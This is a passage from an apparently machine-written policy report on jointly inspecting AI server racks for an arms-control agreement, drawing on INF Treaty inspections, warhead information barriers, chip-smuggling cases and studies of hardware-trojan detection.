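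Next, the Prover lists the units it will bring, including enough extras for samples and spares, with each unit's serial number and firmware hash. It sends the Verifier a hash of this list and reveals the list on delivery. The hash prevents the Prover from changing the list once it knows which units the Verifier will examine closely. Keeping the list secret until delivery makes it harder for the Verifier to trace particular units or tamper with them on the way. The Prover should include a long random number in the list, because serial numbers follow patterns and the Verifier might otherwise guess the list's contents and check the guesses against the hash.

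The Prover then delivers the units with no data on them. Shipping labels could show the Verifier where the Prover keeps its equipment, so the Prover has good reason to repack everything before delivery. The Prover could also hide something in the packaging, so both teams unpack every crate and send the packaging out. From then on, the parts stay in a store with two locks, and each side holds the key to one.

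A joint draw assigns each unit to the container, to closer examination (which may destroy it) or to the spares. In the Los Alamos scheme the inspectors make the choice, but with an AI rack the Prover has a reason to take part. If the Verifier's country makes the chips, the Verifier might have altered a few at the factory, and if it made the choice, it could put those in the container and send clean ones to the laboratory. With the secret-number method, neither side can control the result. A side that sees the other's number first might refuse to reveal its own, so the rules would have to count a refusal as a failed examination.

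An engineer from one side handles each part while an engineer from the other watches, and only one part at a time leaves the store for each workbench. This makes it hard for the Prover to present the same good tray twice. The Verifier could take more pictures than agreed, or use a probe to copy a key. To prevent this, the facility would store all images where neither side could remove them alone, and the parties would avoid electrical contact with any chip that already held a secret key, unless both had approved the instrument.

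Brotz's approach to building trusted equipment is useful for both the examination and the assembly. At each stage of development, inspectors compare the result with something they already trust to check that it has all the agreed functions and no others. For a circuit board, they check the circuit diagram against the requirements, the list of connections against the diagram, and the physical layout against that list. Some of these comparisons are exact. If the inspectors have an approved copy of a program, the installed copy fails if a single bit differs. Without an approved copy, they have to work out what the program does, which takes longer and leaves more doubt.

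Both teams first search the container's empty shell, which gives them a starting point they can trust. The Prover's technicians then install the power equipment, cooling, trays and cables in that order, and both sides photograph and sign off each layer before the next one covers it. The Prover could leave a recorder or an extra cable behind a panel, and a Verifier's engineer standing close by could drop something in. Counting every tool and screw that enters and leaves the work area would help catch both.

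The engineers then switch the rack on and run programs that both sides have read. The Verifier should pick the inputs at the last moment, because the Prover might have built hardware that recognises a standard test and behaves well only during it. This is easier with an AI rack, which needs only numbers as input, than with the instruments used in nuclear inspections. MacArthur and colleagues point out that testing those instruments realistically takes kilograms of nuclear material that belongs to the host, and that it's hard to think of a way to insert a test sample without the host knowing which one it is. Afterwards the parties wipe the rack's drives, in case either side has used the test to leave software behind, and check the firmware hashes again.

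Both sides sign a record of the units, connections, test results, corrections and rejected parts. A later dispute could depend on an image of one circuit board, and each side would have a motive to doctor it. Each side can take home a hash of the complete record, including the images, so that any later change can be detected. The images can stay in the facility in a safe with two locks, so that the Verifier doesn't leave with details of the Prover's hardware.

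Finally, the parties close the container, and each applies its own seals and photographs the other's. The same people should watch without a break from the signing until the last seal is on, in case the Prover tries to reach inside. The Verifier could hide a tracking device in one of its seals, so the Prover should examine them beforehand and choose which to use from a larger batch. The Prover then takes the container away and has sole control of it for months, although the facility was meant to avoid giving it such a long time alone with the hardware. During that time, the Verifier has to rely on the seals and sensors in place of its next test.

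### When something does not match

Some mismatches will be typing errors. If two digits of a serial number are swapped, the label on the part and the maker's documents should show the correct number. Both sides can then sign a correction and leave the original entry visible. But a Prover could pass off a substituted unit as a typing error, so it would be sensible to examine any unit with a corrected entry as closely as a sampled one.

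Faults are harder to judge. Cankaya warns that a cheater has a ready excuse if the parties dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the Verifier treats every technical bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken US confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence. He leaves open what an investigation should consist of, which he says is partly a political question.

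He does, however, distinguish between kinds of failure in his own system for auditing AI computations. A Prover that can't produce the data it committed to has failed outright. If the two sides rerun a computation and the result doesn't match the recorded one, they investigate. If their computers produce different results from each other, no result leaves the facility until someone finds out why. The inventory could use similar rules. The Prover would fail if it couldn't produce a listed unit, and an unexpected measurement would prompt an investigation. If two instruments gave different readings, the engineers would check the instruments first.

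Repeating a test removes many accidental failures. About four of the sample rack's 400 parts would fail the first test by accident, but if each failure is a random glitch, only about one such rack in 25 would have a part that fails twice. However, a test that detects 90 percent of alterations will detect only 81 percent if a part has to fail twice before anyone acts. The parties can avoid this loss by replacing every part that fails once and using the second test only to decide whether the failure needs explaining.

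If it does, the agreed escalation could have four stages:

1. The engineers repeat the measurement with an instrument from the other side.
2. They compare the part with others of the same model from the delivery.
3. They open it together, even if this destroys it.
4. They refer the case to a political body, with the part and all the measurements.

Each stage reveals more about the Prover's hardware than the one before, so both sides have a reason to stop as soon as they have an explanation. The replacement for a rejected part comes from the spares under joint seal. The Prover delivered those spares before the draw, so it can't respond to a rejection with a specially prepared part.

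MacArthur and colleagues let either party veto the design of an instrument. It seems reasonable to extend the veto to individual units, so that either side could keep a part out of the container without giving a reason. An accusation of cheating should require much more, such as a joint finding at the third stage. If rejecting a doubtful part amounted to accusing a foreign government, engineers might hesitate to do it.

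With an unlimited right to reject, the Verifier could delay the Prover's containers, and the Prover could learn from each rejection what the Verifier can detect. Cankaya also warns that a dishonest device can send information one bit at a time by failing on purpose. If an instrument from the Verifier had picked up a secret, it could fail parts in a pattern, and ten pass-or-fail choices could identify one of 1,024 prearranged messages. He proposes that the parties agree on a limit for faults and treat any beyond it as suspicious. A limit on rejections would serve the same purpose here.

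### Who guards the building and supplies the instruments

The facility is itself an enclosure, so both sides have to inspect it before using it to inspect anything else. It would be easier to search than a rack, because it can start as an empty building with very little electronics. But the host government could seize the building and everything in it if the agreement broke down. A site in a neutral country would reduce that risk, but the Prover would then have to move its containers across borders, where the Verifier might follow them to their destination. Containers would be harder to follow in ordinary traffic if the site were in the Prover's territory.

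Wherever the building stands, each side would want its own guards and its own lock on every door. The host also needs rules for admitting foreigners to a sensitive place, which arms control specialists call managed access. The UK government (2010) describes it as giving uncleared people access to sensitive facilities under an agreed procedure. Sensors can help the guards. Cankaya suggests that the Verifier install radio and sound detectors that can send it only an alarm, not what they pick up. The cameras and other monitoring equipment need checking as well, and *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) includes facility monitoring in its advice on building equipment that inspectors can authenticate.

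Whoever last had an inspection instrument could have tampered with it. The Verifier may doubt the image from a scanner that the Prover supplies, and the Prover may suspect that a scanner from the Verifier keeps a copy. Johnston and Warner considered instruments that the inspected country builds, controls and operates, and suspected that it might be impossible to make the results believable to inspectors. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) lists years of research and several field demonstrations, but still calls authentication an open problem in arms control.

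A joint facility makes the problem somewhat smaller, because an instrument that never leaves the building can't carry secrets out. Each side could bring its own cameras, scales and X-ray machines, which don't connect to the hardware, and measure the same part. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar approach to monitoring network traffic, with independently designed devices from the Prover, the Verifier and a credible third party, and an automatic alert if their results differ. Neither side could then falsify a result alone, though instruments that agree could still all miss the same thing.

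Instruments that connect to the hardware, such as firmware readers, could also alter it. The two sides would do better to build these instruments together, or to have a mixed team buy several copies on the open market, use one and take the others apart. Harack and colleagues also suggest developing verification equipment in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw, because even great powers working together might miss something.

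The people and the procedure need testing too. Brotz recommends blind trials, in which one organisation prepares altered and unaltered designs and another tries to tell them apart. He would count both the altered designs it misses and the unaltered ones it wrongly rejects. Two governments could do this with a spare rack before the first real container arrived. Each would hide unlisted processors, radios and altered boards for the other side's engineers to find. The trials would let both governments estimate their chance of detecting a hidden part, at least for the tricks each was willing to show the other.

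## What past inspections show

The closest precedents for a joint inventory of AI hardware are nuclear arms control, where rival governments inspected each other's missiles for years, and the server trade, where companies and officials try to check where AI chips have gone.

### Thirteen years outside a missile factory

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The ban was hard to verify at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Missiles left the factory by rail in closed canisters, so an observer at the gate could not see which type was inside.

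The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the factory and watch everything that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Inspections began in July 1988 and lasted thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how American inspectors, working in pairs, patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched the portal in shifts around the clock. Soviet escorts and linguists attended every measurement. The inspectors wrote the results on forms both sides had agreed on, in two originals, one for each government.

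A size limit made the work manageable. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the Utah plant each week. The Soviet inspectors could monitor every vehicle that left, but few were large enough to hold a missile. The Americans had to declare any that might carry something as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, a banned American missile. The limits were 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, and negotiators later reduced the length to 3.25 metres. The inspectors checked the cargo of declared vehicles with a measuring tape and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections. The Soviet monitoring equipment took more than a year to arrive and start working, so the inspectors at first relied on visual checks.

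According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet negotiators proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and image any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile in its container. The images would show the missile's length and diameter, which inspectors couldn't measure by tape through a closed canister. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan for this and used it to measure the missile's second stage. Two dimensions were enough to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, so the inspectors didn't need to understand the rest of the missile's design.

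Baker finds no known major failure in the verification system of the INF Treaty and its strongest successors, and says it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Most of the inspections used only simple measurements. This record is encouraging, but too few attempts are known to say how often the system would have caught a determined cheater.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

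CargoScan came into use at the end of March 1990, nearly 21 months after the inspections began. In June 1989, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish the building for it. The Americans then had to deliver and test the machine, and Soviet officials would have to approve the equipment and operating procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That month, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that some officials thought the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill", because complicated instruments were causing delays.

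The two governments signed a long memorandum in December 1989 that covered almost everything about the inspections, including the requirements for CargoScan. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January and declared the machine ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about how it stored data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together and whether the X-rays were safe. The American commander at the site replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised its use, but the Soviets disagreed.

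On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans took their usual measurements and asked to scan it, but the Soviets would not move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it under constant observation in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. It stayed there for more than a week.

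On 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. The American commander objected, had it photographed and used a treaty right to have the canister opened so his team could look inside. Two more railcars carrying missiles left that day. The inspectors examined them by hand but could not scan them.

The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the quarrel a narrow technical dispute, but reported that the protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. It also reported that the administration feared critics would use such disputes to attack new arms treaties. A small delegation from each government then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that satisfied the Soviets and left the machine able to do what the memorandum required.

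Soviet officials worried about what an instrument records, who controls it and whether it can do harm, and a Prover in a hardware verification facility would have the same worries. The argument came after both governments had signed a detailed agreement, so a clause that permits "X-ray imaging" of a power supply would probably not prevent a similar argument. The parties would need to approve the particular machine, including its storage, before the first container arrived.

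The right to open the canister was useful because it didn't depend on CargoScan. An AI agreement could likewise name a cruder check to replace each instrument if one side withdrew consent to its use. For example, if the Prover refused to let a power supply go through the scanner, the engineers could open the power supply by hand.

The Soviets could also ship missiles out during the dispute, because they owned the plant and the railway. At a joint facility, the hardware would stay in a store with two locks until both sides were satisfied. This would give the Prover a reason to settle a dispute quickly, but the Verifier could exploit that pressure by prolonging the dispute.

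Hosts at both plants were cautious about the other side's equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet monitoring building arrived in the United States as four prefabricated modules, which American officials inspected at the airport before taking them to Utah. A Prover could likewise inspect the cameras and scales that a Verifier brought.

### Instruments that give only a yes or a no

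Each side could let the other learn the length of a missile. Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect, because a radiation measurement that confirms the presence of plutonium can also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Engineers try to prevent this with an information barrier, a box of electronics between the detector and the inspectors. The electronics compare the measurement with criteria that both sides have agreed on and show only a green or a red light.

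The inspectors have to authenticate this box and the host has to certify it, so both must trust the same electronics. The host could rig the box to show green whenever a hidden switch is closed, or the inspectors could rig it to store the full measurement.

The UK and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain may not share weapon designs with it, so the need for secrecy was real. Engineers from the two countries jointly developed an information barrier. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they used it on a radioactive cobalt source that stood in for a warhead. The countries also swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts from an imaginary nuclear state and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons.

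Even if the parties design the box together, the one in front of them may not match the agreed drawings, so they also need something like the random choice among copies that MacArthur and colleagues propose.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton University tried to make the electronics easier to trust by using very old parts. They built a measuring instrument around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II. Its roughly 3,500 transistors are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers also had no reason to expect that arms inspectors would use it, so they are unlikely to have hidden anything in it to deceive them. Someone could still forge an old chip, but the microscope would help to expose the forgery.

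According to Nvidia, each GPU in the GB200 rack has 208 billion transistors, about 60 million times as many as a 6502. A 6502 would also be too slow to replace the processor in a fast gateway. The original version ran at about a million cycles per second and handled 8 bits at a time. Even if it moved one byte per cycle, it would carry only 8 megabits per second, while each of the rack's cluster network adapters can carry 400 gigabits per second. Old processors might be fast enough for a seal, a temperature sensor or a power meter that sends one reading a second.

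Inspectors can also compare an item with a trusted reference, such as a warhead that both sides believe is genuine. Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in 2014 that never records the secret measurement. Suppose that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would leave *T* marks in a detector. The host secretly puts *N* − *T* marks in the detector beforehand, where *N* is a number both sides know. If the item is genuine, the total afterwards is

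(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*,

apart from random variation. The inspectors see only *N*, which tells them nothing about the design. A fake that produced a different number of marks, *T*′, would give *N* − *T* + *T*′.

The host could try to hide a fake by preloading *N* − *T*′ marks instead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference and which on the item. A set rigged for the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of being used on the reference, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The proposal uses detectors filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles, so the measurement needs no electronics that someone could have altered. Glaser, Goldston and colleagues later tested the idea on metal cubes.

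The method depends on the reference being genuine. With warheads, the inspectors could pick one at random from a missile in service, since a state would be unlikely to arm its own forces with fakes. With a power supply or a fan, which holds few secrets, the parties could buy a reference on the open market and compare it openly with the part in the enclosure. They would have more trouble with a GPU, because nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical.

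Since the 1990s, researchers have made trusted instruments for inspecting warheads simpler and more open. But they have not found a general way to prove that a piece of electronics contains no hidden flaw, even though these instruments are far simpler than a server and engineers designed many of them to be easy to inspect.

### Fake servers with real-looking labels

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without the required export licences. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the allegations.

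Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them on to China. To conceal this from the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones.

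The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Beforehand, according to the indictment, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes, then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that this happened in December 2025 and that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

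The indictment also describes problems with the auditors. CNN (2026) reported that Sun allegedly once sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was off-site enjoying entertainment that the buying company had paid for. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for the servers it was ordering.

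Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his delayed trial will begin in March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) attributes the delay to a grand jury's demand for documents from Super Micro. Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

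If someone can move a label, reading it doesn't confirm which hardware it is attached to. Counting has a similar weakness, because a thousand boxes with correct serial numbers might contain no working servers. Both checks are more useful when engineers open the unit and compare the label with something harder to transfer, such as a pattern in the part itself or a key inside the chip.

A false label can also hide a real chip. In another American case, Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors accused Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent brand. An undercover agent allegedly watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Gong was in custody awaiting further proceedings at the time of the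 report.

A Prover could put dummy GPUs in the container to get credit for declaring chips that it was using somewhere else. It could also hide a processor in the container under a label for something harmless. Engineers who check only that the labels match the list would miss both.

### Trackers inside the shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Its sources said that in one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

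The authorities were trying to enforce export rules, which is different from spying on another state's armed forces under a treaty. But the reports would worry any Prover that buys hardware from the Verifier's country. Even if the Prover lets nobody near its containers, a tracker added to the parts before delivery could reveal their location by sending a single message from the secret site.

A steel container blocks many radio signals, but a tracker could store its position and transmit it when someone opens the door. A tracker built into a networked device could also send data through the container's own network connection. The Prover would therefore want to unpack and open everything, including equipment from a supplier it normally trusts.

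The Verifier and the Prover both want to open a power supply, the Verifier to look for an undeclared processor and the Prover to look for a tracker. A thorough search would protect both, provided each side watched the other's people while the cover was off.

### What inspectors can learn by hand

Engineers in a data center can learn a good deal about the hardware without laboratory equipment by looking at it, counting it, reading its serial numbers, weighing it and tracing its cables. These methods are cheap, and neither side has to trust complicated electronics. The table shows what each method could establish about a rack and how a Prover might defeat that method.

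| Method | What it can establish | How a Prover could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking into an opened tray | Visible parts match the agreed photographs | Imitate a part, or hide something inside one |
| Counting | The number of units of each apparent type | Install dummies or a different model in the same casing |
| Reading serial numbers | The labels match the committed list | Move, copy or replace the labels |
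| Weighing | No large part is missing or added | Add ballast, or remove metal to offset an addition |
| Tracing cables | Which visible ports connect to each other | Use a radio, or make the connection inside a circuit board |

Weighing individual trays can reveal smaller additions than weighing a whole rack. A full GB200 rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so a scale accurate to 0.1 percent would leave an uncertainty of about 1.4 kilograms. It could miss a smartphone, which weighs around 200 grams and contains a processor, storage and several radios. If the engineers instead weighed a 30-kilogram tray to the nearest 10 grams, they could detect an extra 200 grams, as long as unmodified trays of the same model differ by much less than that. Trays might vary in their screws, thermal paste and leftover coolant, so the engineers would have to weigh many of them before setting a tolerance. A Prover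 that knew the tolerance could still hide a 200-gram device by cutting the same weight from a metal bracket.

Cable tracing works well for the rack's outside connections. From the network adapters, USB ports and display ports in the sample record, the engineers would have at least 144 ports to check, which would take about five hours at two minutes each. The connections between the GPUs are much harder to trace. Each of the 72 GPUs is linked to each of the 18 switch chips, and the copper cables for these 1,296 links run inside four closed cartridges. The engineers would have to open the cartridges or test each link electrically. At one minute per link, testing them all would take nearly 22 hours.

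No published study measures the labour needed for a joint inventory of an AI rack. A rough estimate is that the inventory would take about 67 hours, assuming an hour to open, photograph and close each of the 35 trays and power shelves, four minutes to check each of 400 parts, and five hours for the outside ports. If two people from each side took part, each government would need about 134 hours of labour per rack. This excludes X-ray images, electrical tests on the cartridges and dismantling any chips.

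Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At $130,000 and 1,800 working hours a year, the Verifier would pay about $10,000 in salaries for each rack. The delay might cost the Prover more. If a rack costs $3 million and has a working life of four years, every ten idle days waste about $20,000 of its value. Both sums are under 1 percent of the rack's assumed price.

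Staffing may limit inspections more than money does. A team of thirty full-time inspectors, the size of the American team at Votkinsk, would have 54,000 working hours a year. At 134 hours per rack, they could examine about 400 racks, or 29,000 GPUs. That might be enough for a small fleet of military containers, but not for a whole country's AI chips. This estimate assumes that all thirty people inspect hardware, whereas the Votkinsk team included linguists, cooks and medical staff.

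Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips in data centers would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. His estimate is for chips with built-in verification mechanisms. A complete inventory of a container would cost more per chip, because engineers would also have to examine the pumps, power supplies and everything else inside.

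Recruitment could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, far more than inspectors do. The pay gap might be smaller for inventory work, which mostly needs people who understand circuit boards, firmware and cabling. But these people would also have to live with the restrictions of a secure site. A nurse at Votkinsk, whose letter the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission to leave a day ahead and were always escorted when they went out. She and her colleagues also worked 12-hour monitoring shifts several times a week, and someone at the end of such a shift might easily miss a swapped chip.

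### How far missiles and warheads resemble servers

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for one kind of object and knew its minimum size, so they could ignore any van too small to hold a missile stage. Engineers examining a container cannot use size to rule out a recorder or a radio, since either could fit inside a plug. A size limit would help with a narrower question, such as whether the container holds an extra rack or even an extra tray.

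American inspectors could tell allowed missiles from banned ones by their dimensions. Size is less informative for GPUs, because two generations can fit in the same rack, and the same GPU can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Nuclear material is also easier to inspect because it emits radiation that inspectors can detect from outside a closed box, while a GPU that is switched off emits nothing that identifies it.

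The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed for thirteen years, so if they made a mistake about one missile, they could still notice something wrong with the next. But the compute container leaves after one examination, and its location is secret from then on. Votkinsk would be a better model for the doors of the hardware verification facility, where a permanent team could check every crate, tool and spare part on its way in or out.

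Warhead instruments have more in common with the container's monitoring devices. In both cases, one side must believe a result without seeing the secret data behind it. However, an information barrier is used to answer one question about one object, while an inventory of a single rack covers more than 400 parts and the connections between them. A red light might therefore leave the engineers unable to tell which part had failed.

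Using two national teams has strong precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties to two-country agreements inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution far more often. The researchers recommend a new international organisation for a worldwide AI treaty, but an agreement covering two rivals' secret containers would be closer to the INF Treaty.

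AI hardware changes faster than missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while much of the chemical weapons treaty's inspection protocol from 1997 still works. If the parties took as long to approve an instrument as the Soviets and Americans took with CargoScan, the Prover might be using a different rack by the time they finished. They would do better to approve general tools, such as scales, cameras and X-ray machines, that they could reuse on each new generation. They would still need new reference photographs, weights and wiring diagrams for every model.

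## What imaging and sampling reveal about chips and circuit boards

Laboratory images can show what is inside a part that inspectors could otherwise only weigh and photograph. Engineers can X-ray a circuit board without ruining it. The transistors in an AI chip are much smaller than the features of a circuit board, and the only practical way to see them in detail destroys the chip. The two sides would therefore have to destroy some chips and use statistics to judge the rest.

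### Looking inside a circuit board

A server's circuit board consists of layers of copper wiring separated by fibreglass, with chips and smaller components soldered to the outside. A camera can't capture the inner layers or the joints beneath a large chip, so someone could hide a part in either place. X-rays pass more easily through fibreglass than through copper or solder. A single X-ray image shows all the layers on top of one another. Tomography separates them by computing a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at many angles.

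The smallest part the engineers could find depends on how much of the board each image covers. Suppose the board measures 500 by 400 millimetres and the detector has 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. If one image covered the whole board, each pixel would represent a quarter of a millimetre. Some ordinary capacitors and resistors measure only 0.4 by 0.2 millimetres, so an extra one would cover a pixel or two and the engineers could easily miss it. If each image covered a square 40 millimetres across, the same part would cover 20 by 10 pixels, but the engineers would need 130 images. For tomography, they would have to repeat those images from many angles.

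An extra part is easier to find by comparing the board's image with one of a reference board that both sides trust. Software can line up the two images and mark the differences. Unaltered boards also differ from one another, because solder spreads unevenly and a manufacturer may buy the same capacitor from two suppliers, so the engineers would have to image many of them to learn which differences are normal. If someone had altered every board at the factory, the reference board would have the same extra part and the comparison would miss it. To guard against this, the engineers could take the reference board apart and account for everything on it, or compare it with the manufacturer's wiring plan.

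A Prover could also disguise a chip as an ordinary component, such as a ceramic capacitor. X-rays would help detect this, because a ceramic capacitor contains a regular stack of metal plates and a chip does not. A second piece of silicon inside a genuine chip's package would be harder to notice, since thin silicon absorbs few of the X-rays used on boards, though its metal connections would be easier to see.

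In blind trials like those Brotz recommends, one team could add smaller and smaller parts to spare boards until the other team stopped finding them. The result would apply only to that model of board and that X-ray machine, so each new rack would need new trials. Because X-rays can disturb the data in some memory chips, it would also be sensible to check the firmware hashes again after imaging.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

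Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, each of which is a ready-made group of transistors that performs a simple operation. Filler cells, which do no computing, occupy the gaps. A hardware trojan could be a working cell where the design has filler, or one working cell in place of another.

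In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether engineers could find such changes by comparing a chip with its design file. They used four chips that Moos had designed, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm technology. The cells lie beneath the chip's metal wiring, so the researchers worked from the back of the chip. In a process that destroys the chip, they milled away most of the silicon, dissolved more with a chemical and photographed the cells with a scanning electron microscope.

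Nobody could add trojans to existing chips, so Moos changed the design files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the searchers did not know what to look for or where. For each chip, they had to find four added cells and six replaced ones. Their software aligned the images with the design. To find added cells, it searched for vias, small metal connections that appear as bright dots, where the design had filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with an example of the type named in the design.

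| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Hours of microscope time | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
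| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With so few cells, the true detection rate for that kind of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

It also raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. That is a low rate, but only 37 of the 554 cells it flagged, or about one in 15, were real changes. A person would have to examine the flagged cells before anyone accused a government of cheating. Puschner and colleagues traced 161 of the errors to debris or dust. Ruhr University Bochum notes that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers expected a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software to improve the results.

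These chips were small compared with Nvidia's GPU in the GB200 rack, which has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon across the two large chips in its package. At the speed the researchers achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, to photograph the GPU. A hundred microscopes could finish in about 25 days. Imaging would probably take longer than these estimates, because the GPU's transistors are packed more tightly than those on the 28 nm chip and the images would need finer detail. At the same rate of errors per square millimetre as on the 28 nm chip, the software would raise about 600,000 false alarms.

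Checking the wiring would take even longer, because the engineers would have to photograph and then remove each metal layer in turn. Harack and colleagues say this could in theory reveal a chip's whole design, but that its feasibility is unclear.

### Changes that leave the picture the same

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same images to find out why the 28 nm chip had been harder. The cause might have been poor image quality, which a better microscope would fix, or some types of cell might look alike.

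They compared cell types by the positions of their vias. For each type, they aligned 50 imaged examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so that dust or noise on one example did not count. They then scored every pair of types that had the same width but different functions, from 0 if no vias matched to 1 if all did.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips but 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip had a perfect score, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. Most of the closest matches had opposite functions. For instance, some buffers and inverters on the 28 nm chip had identical vias, although a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter reverses it.

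With this method, the researchers found all 24 replaced cells from the original test. False alarms fell sharply to 30 on the 90 nm chip and 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip, bright flaws in the images registered as vias and caused more than 5,000 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

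The perfect detection score is weak evidence that the method would catch a skilled attacker, because the original test placed its changes at random. An attacker who knew which cells looked alike would swap those. The researchers modified the design of a small processor called Ibex in this way. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, was enough to make it treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but the dataset contained images of the cells they swapped, and those images would not have revealed the change.

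A sharper microscope would therefore solve only part of the problem. The researchers think cells will become even harder to tell apart as chips shrink, although they had only one chip as advanced as 28 nm, and AI chips are now several generations beyond that. They also found that new designs can guard against swapped cells by barring the nine types of cell involved in the five matching pairs, which increased the processor's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still use the barred cells, but no permitted cell would look the same, so the swap would be visible. Two governments could require this for a chip they designed together, but it would not help with existing GPUs.

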